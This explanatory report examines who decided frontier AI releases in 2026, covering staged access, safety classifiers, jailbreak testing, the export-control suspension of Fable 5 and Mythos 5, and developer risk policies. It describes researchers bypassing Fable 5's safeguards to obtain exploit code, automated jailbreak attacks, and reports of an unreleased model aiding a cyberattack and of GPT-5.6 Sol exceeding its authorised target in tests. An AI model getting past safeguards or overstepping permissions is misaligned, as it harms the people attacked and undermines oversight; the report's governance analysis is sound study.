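# Who decides when a frontier AI model moves from limited trial to general release, and on what evidence

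## What a limited trial and a general release are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Before releasing a new one to everybody, companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) usually use it themselves, let outsiders test it, and increasingly give it to a few approved customers. A limited trial is this kind of early use under controlled conditions, either with selected users or in a test environment. General release makes the model available to any customer or member of the public. Deciding when to move from one to the other has become harder because the newest models can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software, which helps criminals as much as defenders.

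### The usual path

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own automated agents | Whatever it chooses to log | Yes, at once |
| Outside testing | Hired evaluators, government institutes, bug-bounty hunters | Results of deliberate tests and attacks | Yes |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Real work by a few skilled, friendly users | Yes |
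| Trusted access | Applicants who pass vetting | Real work by a larger group of known users | Yes, user by user |
| General release through a service | Any customer | Traffic at full scale, hostile use included, as far as monitoring reaches | Yes, though customers may by then depend on it |
| Release of weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Only what users make public | No |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model privately and strip off its protections.

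Models can cause harm even in internal use. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since deactivated the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that far less is public about how they decide to do this than about external releases.

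When a trial is limited to selected partners, the developer chooses who can test the model and report on it, which is a problem. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly because testers may fear losing access if they share unflattering results.

Developers can observe the most when they offer a model as a hosted service. Anthropic keeps all traffic for its most capable models for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. A developer can also suspend a service. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within weeks of launching them in June 2026, and later restored it. Developers can't withdraw weights once they are out, and weights can leak before their planned release. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service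 before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

A model can be at several of these steps at once, so whether it has been released can depend on which of its abilities one means. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a group of testers could use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to widen that access later, for defensive use.

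### The model and its safeguards

People often use "the model" to mean both the trained network and everything the developer has built around it. Safeguards are measures that prevent or detect harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on users. Developers train refusals into the network itself, so the network and its safeguards are not fully separate. Developers now rely heavily on safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests or answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks.

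Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 illustrate the distinction. Their system card describes them as two configurations of the same model. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, goes to vetted partners.

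Suppose the partners use Mythos 5 for two months and nothing goes wrong. That is decent evidence about what the network can do for skilled users and how it behaves when nobody is trying to abuse it, but almost none about whether Fable 5's cyber classifiers would stop a criminal. The partners' requests never encountered those classifiers, and a vetted defender has little reason to try to get around them. Giving Fable 5 itself to friendly customers provides only limited evidence, because in more than 95% of sessions the classifiers don't intervene.

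Some results from Mythos 5 do carry over to Fable 5. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment, a set of tests for deception and other unwanted conduct, on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would do about as well. That seems fair, since the two share a network. Mythos 5's dangerous abilities also set an upper limit on Fable 5's, and anyone who defeats the classifiers can reach that limit.

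The safeguards therefore need a separate test in which people try to break them. In one set of Anthropic's results, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks while the classifiers were on, but nobody was trying to evade them. In separate tests of evasion, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first look. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all jailbreaks, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This approach only works if Anthropic can still monitor how the model is used.

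The combination also keeps changing, and each change produces something new to test. Fable 5 came back on 1 July 2026 as a different product, with the same network but a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique behind the suspension "in over 99% of cases". That figure applies only to this known technique, not to others that attackers may try. With Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic changed the network and also loosened the rules so that users could look for vulnerabilities in source code.

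### Thresholds and system cards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards or a new decision. A model can reach one long before release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then still an internal model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own risk policy, "critical" cyber capability means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra's rollout began less than four weeks later.

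Crossing the threshold changed the conditions of release but did not rule it out. Ziosi and colleagues found that Meta tied thresholds to outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development", whereas Anthropic and OpenAI required stronger protections at each successive threshold. They also found that developers often don't include a safety margin for tests that understate what a model can do. The significance of crossing a threshold therefore depends on which company set it.

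Much of what the public knows about such findings comes from the system card, the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) usefully covers internal deployment, capabilities and safeguards in separate parts. But OpenAI promised to publish the details of Astra's safety testing in the system card at launch, so outsiders could check the full reasoning only once the decision had been made public.

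### What can come of a trial, and on what grounds

After a trial, the developer can release the model, release it with restrictions, run the trial longer, or keep the model inside the company or with a small group of users, for a time or indefinitely (non-release). In late 2026, release with restrictions is the usual choice at the frontier. Anthropic, for example, opened Fable to all users behind strong safeguards and told organisations with a use for the abilities those safeguards block to apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The Mythos line looks more like a trial that Anthropic keeps extending. Every version from Claude Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5.2 in November has gone only to vetted organisations, though their number has grown.

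None of these outcomes has to be final, except the publication of a model's weights. Under general risk-management standards, as Ziosi and colleagues describe them, the developer repeats the assessment after every new protection and may still halt a deployment or recall a product.

The reasons people give for choosing one outcome over another include what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how much benefit release would bring. If the model adds little to what criminals already have, the other reasons hardly matter. Anthropic moved from a restricted Mythos Preview to a general release of Fable 5 on the strength of its safeguards. Safeguards that block harmless work reduce the benefit of release. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5's classifiers would frustrate some users, and for the time being it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model.

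The remaining ground is whether the outside world has had time to prepare, for example by letting defenders repair important software before attackers get the same tool. It differs from the other grounds because a trial can go flawlessly and still not give the world enough time. That depends on how long the trial lasts and who gets the model in the meantime.

### GPT-2 and the changing sense of "staged release"

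All four grounds appear in OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than anything described above. That February, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the trained model for fear of malicious use and publish only a much smaller version. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI recast the policy as a "staged release". It published the weights of versions with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November, and could not withdraw them once they were public.

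In the meantime, four research institutions studied the model, and OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of abuse. In OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) listed benefits such as code completion and grammar correction. They hoped the nine months had also given researchers time to reduce the risks and the public time to become more wary of what it reads. They found people discussing misuse but little evidence of anyone carrying it out, and acknowledged that state-backed groups would be hard to detect.

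The evidence that protections would work was poor. Released weights come with no built-in filter, so protection depended largely on detecting machine-written text. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. In November it had a detector that caught about 95% and said this was too low for use on its own, but it still released the full model.

The capability evidence pointed both ways. In August OpenAI cited a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, and said that results like this made it more cautious. By November Cornell had scored the credibility of the different model sizes, giving the full model 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72. The small increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The comparison was now with the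 version already released rather than with real journalism. That is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it means that every stage makes the next one look like a small step. Waiting was also becoming less useful, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Each stage of GPT-2's release offered a different version of the model, which anyone could download. Today's stages mostly keep the same model and change who may use it and for what. The post *Staged release* notes this shift, saying that for models companies offer only as a service, the term has no precise definition and can mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a few users, or switching off some features. It argues that the practice was unlikely to matter much while models were well short of dangerous abilities, but would probably matter more once modest advances could enable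 catastrophic misuse. The developers' own assessments of Astra and Mythos suggest that models are now much closer to that point.

The time between limited trial and general release has also shrunk. GPT-2's staged release took nine months, while Astra's first business users were to get access only days before ordinary paying customers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A gap of a few days may expose a broken filter, but it is too short for a study like Cornell's.

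In 2019 OpenAI alone decided when GPT-2 moved to its next stage. In 2026 US export controls led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic needed the government's approval before it restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. One question is whether the authority to move a model from trial to general release lies with the developer, the developer within legal limits, a national security agency, or a regulator that licenses each model. Another is how far evidence from a trial can support a general release when the participants were few, vetted and well-disposed, and often used the model with different safeguards from those the public will get.

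## How release was decided in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own to withhold a model from the public. By the end of June, the US government had forced two Anthropic models off the market and was approving OpenAI's customers one at a time. By autumn, both companies were again announcing releases as their own decisions.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

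On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general release. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how the company reached this decision. The process began early in training, when Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable and worried that it might damage the company's internal systems. So, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours for an alignment review (a check for deception, recklessness and other conduct its developers don't want) before letting staff use the model widely. The review went well, and staff got an early version on 24 February. But Anthropic acknowledges that it found some problems in its safety processes only after it had begun using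 the model.

Further testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that giving everyone the model would speed up attackers as well as defenders, so it chose to give it to defenders first.

Anthropic's own rules did not require this. The company says in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", meaning its policy on catastrophic risks. Its assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expected the risk to stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. Under the policy, Anthropic was therefore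 free to decide how to handle the ability that worried it most. Its decision in April speaks well of its judgement, but its managers could apparently have sold the model to everyone without breaking any rule.

The announcement also alarmed Washington. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to the capital and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials were still designing the scheme when the next two models were ready.

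### The general release of Fable 5

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it decided it had those safeguards, put Fable 5 on general release, and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

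The main grounds for release were that no one had found a universal jailbreak for the new classifiers in the 1,000-hour bug bounty, and that the classifiers had little effect on ordinary users, with fewer than 5% of sessions falling back to Claude Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute's partial progress towards a universal jailbreak was evidence against release.

Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful cyber requests sent by one outside partner, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Each was a single request, however, and a serious attacker would keep trying over a long conversation with unpublished techniques. An internal test came closer to this by giving an automated attacker 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and letting it go back and start again whenever the safeguards stopped it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's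 earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said they did not represent real cyber use.

The British result is the most informative of these, and it counts against release. If a skilled team gets part of the way to a universal jailbreak in a short time, it will probably get further with more time. Anthropic's answer was that it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch in time. That approach relies heavily on monitoring, but in the launch announcement Anthropic reported no test of how quickly it would spot an attack. It also set no standard there for how much testing, or what failure rate, would have been good enough.

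Two months of Glasswing played little part in this argument. Anthropic cited the programme to show the benefits of such models, since partners had used Mythos Preview to secure critical software, giving defenders a head start. It was right not to cite their experience as evidence that the public could safely have Fable 5, because the partners had worked without Fable 5's classifiers. The decision on general release rested on separate tests.

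### The export controls

Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

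The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. It advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

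The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer and a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Bove also cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

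Anthropic complied but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that if a finding like this justified recalling a product, no frontier developer could release a new model. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is clear, fair and based on technical facts.

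Over the next two weeks Anthropic tried to reproduce the Amazon results on weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

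Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but outside experts also sharply criticized the suspension. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security company Corridor, had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Fable 5's output in this case was harmless, but weaker evidence about what else it might have produced. An official could reasonably worry that Fable 5's classifiers were blocking access to abilities far more dangerous than anything in GPT-5.5 or Haiku, and that a small gap found within days of launch was a sign of larger ones. But the government does not appear to have published such an argument or any analysis of its own. Nearly all the public technical evidence about the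 suspension comes from Fable 5's developer.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to a group of US organisations. Bove puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in their talks and the company's commitment to work with the government on security assessments. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for a few more days.

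That order is easier to explain by export controls, which depend on who the user is, than by how dangerous each product was, which would seem to favour the reverse order. Anthropic could give the government a list of American organisations using Mythos 5, but could not do that for a product open to the whole world.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July. While the controls were in place, Anthropic worked closely with officials to train a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the few answers that still got through might contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

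It is hard to tell how much the new classifier mattered to the government's decision. Anthropic said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong too, the improvement can't easily explain why the government changed its mind.

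Anthropic had also promised that, for models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to work alongside them. It would also report significant jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that an open fight with an administration able to switch off its products would have threatened those plans. Fable 5's return probably depended as much on a political settlement as on technical findings.

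### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute arose partly because there was no accepted measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed one when Fable 5 returned, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

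| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
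| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may not lower that level, but they may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as CJS-0 by default, however broad or easy it is.

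If Anthropic's tests were right, this rule would have put the Amazon finding at CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything Fable 5 had done. That is convenient for Anthropic, but the principle is sound, because a jailbreak that gives criminals only what they already have does little harm.

The difficulty is that the baseline changes. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Each stronger model that any company releases also lowers the scores of jailbreaks in all other models. OpenAI's comparisons between versions of GPT-2 had a similar effect in 2019. Severity scores can therefore keep falling while the total capability available to attackers grows.

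The proposal also leaves open who has the authority to decide. Anthropic would use the scale to decide how fast to respond to a jailbreak, and promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe ones. It did not propose a level at which a government should suspend a model.

### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and officials asked it to start with a limited release. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI opened a preview to roughly 20 unnamed customers.

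Accounts of the government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the participants as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". AsiaOne reported that only customers approved by the administration could get access, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved them one by one. The press reports suggest that the government could veto individual customers, rather than just being told who they were. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", without law, process or oversight.

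OpenAI's own assessment of Sol arguably weakened the case for a veto. It placed the model below "critical", the top cyber level in the company's risk policy. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. But OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive on one cybersecurity benchmark with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too risky for the public, so an official who accepted Anthropic's judgement had some reason to be cautious about Sol.

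OpenAI said it wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. In under two weeks, about 20 trusted customers could tell it something useful about legitimate use but very little about misuse, since they had no reason to misuse the model. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step towards wider release, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

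The preview ended on 9 July, when OpenAI released all three models to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the administration had approved the release after further tests by CAISI and meetings with OpenAI's technical experts, who had stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases and that any testing was voluntary.

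The official was right that the June order bars mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had publicly said it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and the same government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. A company in that position might well treat a request as an instruction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* pointed out that there were still no binding standards for such releases at the time of the launch.

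No one seems to have published the reasons for the clearance. CAISI does not appear to have released a report on its tests, and the White House was unlikely to explain the permission because it denied having granted it. The public does not know what the testers looked for, what they found, or what would have led them to object.

The published case for release is therefore OpenAI's own, made in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company argued that the models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets. It said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that it had used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It also argued that Sol seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders an opportunity that might shrink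 as later models got better at attacking. However, the system card also reported that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user had not asked for, though it still did so rarely.

OpenAI opened the card with the six points it considered most important, none of which draws on the preview. It simulated ordinary use by having Sol write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, taken from users who allow such use of their data. Sol broke the content rules about as often as GPT-5.5 overall, though sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. The simulation covers far more kinds of people than 20 customers could, but OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Like Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI based its public case for general release mostly on evidence from outside the limited trial.

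### The autumn releases

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, was a harder case than GPT-5.6 because it was the company's first model to reach "critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. At launch the model would do defensive work such as reviewing and patching code, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that it would not create exploits, even to demonstrate a flaw.

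After the cyberattack on Hugging Face involving one of its unreleased models, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a known problem, but a test built around one incident may miss other kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes outside evaluations of Astra's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.

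The Daybreak organisations got access to Astra a few days before everyone else. The delay annoyed users, so OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI considered less dangerous than Astra, had been available only to government-approved customers for 13 days. It is unclear whether any US agency tested Astra before its launch or influenced the timing.

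Anthropic kept Fable public and Mythos restricted. When it released version 5.1 in September, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It released the model anyway, with the same biology safeguards as before. Anthropic also rated the risk from the model's ability to speed up AI research as low, and tests by the outside evaluator METR were consistent with that rating.

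Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic again relied on Fable's safeguards to justify a general release, and took applications for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's observation that this was the company's first release since a third-party report. METR had published that report, on how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, four days earlier. It is unclear whether the report affected the decision, or whether the government used the early access that Anthropic had promised it in June.

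### Who decided, and on what basis

Only the June suspension, and its reversal, rested on a legal power that the government openly invoked.

| Decision | Who held the power | Stated ground | Evidence available to the public | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview goes only to Glasswing partners, 7 April | Anthropic | Its cyber abilities would also help attackers | System card with the company's own and outside tests | None needed; Anthropic's own policy did not require the restriction either |
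| General release of Fable 5, 9 June | Anthropic | Safeguards now strong enough | Bug bounty, outside and internal attacks, partial British progress towards a universal jailbreak | No licence required |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut-off to all users | National security; fear of jailbreaks | Anthropic's account of the Amazon report; no government analysis | Export controls |
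| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department | Progress in talks and Anthropic's commitments | No test results specific to this step | Approval under the export controls |
| Return of Fable 5, 30 June to 1 July | Commerce Department lifted the controls; Anthropic restored access | New classifier and closer cooperation | The 99% figure and CAISI's opinion, both as reported by Anthropic | End of the export controls |
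| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | OpenAI formally; the government reportedly approved each customer | Government request; OpenAI also cited uncertainty about the model's abilities | OpenAI's preview system card | Voluntary cooperation while officials developed the scheme under Executive Order 14409 |
| General release of GPT-5.6, 9 July | Disputed: the government according to Axios' source, OpenAI according to the White House | OpenAI: below "critical", with stronger safeguards. Government: none published | OpenAI's system card; no CAISI report found | No formal approval, according to the White House |
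| Release of GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | OpenAI; any government role unclear | Stronger protections for a "critical" model | System card, including British and Apollo tests | OpenAI's own risk policy; no licence required |
| Release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Anthropic; any government role unclear | Safeguards for the public, verification for Mythos users | Anthropic's launch material | No licence required |

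## The view that the developer should decide under its own policy

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 went on general release once their developers were satisfied, under policies the developers had written. Some people think releases should work this way. OpenAI argued in June against making government screening permanent, and the White House official who denied approving GPT-5.6 described company control as the normal arrangement.

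### The case for the developer

The developer knows its model best, partly because it has versions that nobody else has. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a variant that almost never refuses dangerous requests, with the best available tools attached, to estimate what a determined attacker could make the model do. A government agency can run the same test only if the developer hands over that variant. In August, experts working with OpenAI tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them, including one that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. On this evidence, the company concluded that Astra's cyber capabilities were "critical".

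A developer can also keep testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks in the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic built an automated attacker, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. The company both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, but an automated attacker can test each new version of a classifier without waiting for a bounty to finish.

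The developer can also act quickly. OpenAI published its first warning about Astra's cyber capabilities the day after reaching its conclusion about them. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview before most outsiders knew there was a decision to make. But government can act quickly too, as the Commerce Department did in June.

Finally, the developer bears the consequences of its failures. After the cyberattack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It also added monitoring that requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

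The same incident weakens the case for letting the developer decide. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened, so the company could not have acted within hours. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it was not using them where they were needed.

The argument from consequences also gets weaker as the potential harm gets larger. OpenAI's framework is meant to address harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company can lose only what it has, and most of the harm from such a disaster would fall on other people. Developers therefore have too little incentive to avoid the catastrophes their policies are about, even though they have a strong incentive to avoid embarrassing failures.

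### Who signs, and on what finding

The two main texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. OpenAI last published its framework in full in April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | In-house experts draft a Risk Report | Staff compile a Capabilities Report and, for dangerous models, a Safeguards Report |
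| Who reviews it | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person he designates |
| What the board can do | It usually learns of the decision afterwards; in one special case it must approve | Its safety committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision |
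| What outsiders can do | Publish a critical review, in limited circumstances | Give evidence or an opinion if OpenAI asks |
| What finding permits release | The benefits justify the remaining risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", meaning that its own model adds little to the danger other companies' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors and is set up to have no financial stake in the company.

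Anthropic must get an outside review only if two conditions hold. The first is that the model can replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The second is that the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, calls the first condition "a very high bar". The Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so they may finish after the model is out. They have no power to stop Anthropic, though their comments can embarrass it.

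The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic updated the policy three months after that decision but did not add one.

OpenAI's procedure does cover cyberattacks, and has more steps. Automated tests show whether a model may have reached a "high" or "critical" level. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether it has, or asks for deeper study. If the model has reached either level, staff list how severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger protections, and the chief executive decides. He or his delegate also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group.

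OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties, requires OpenAI to record why it accepts the remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If the company published those conditions before each release, outsiders would know what evidence ought to make it withdraw a model.

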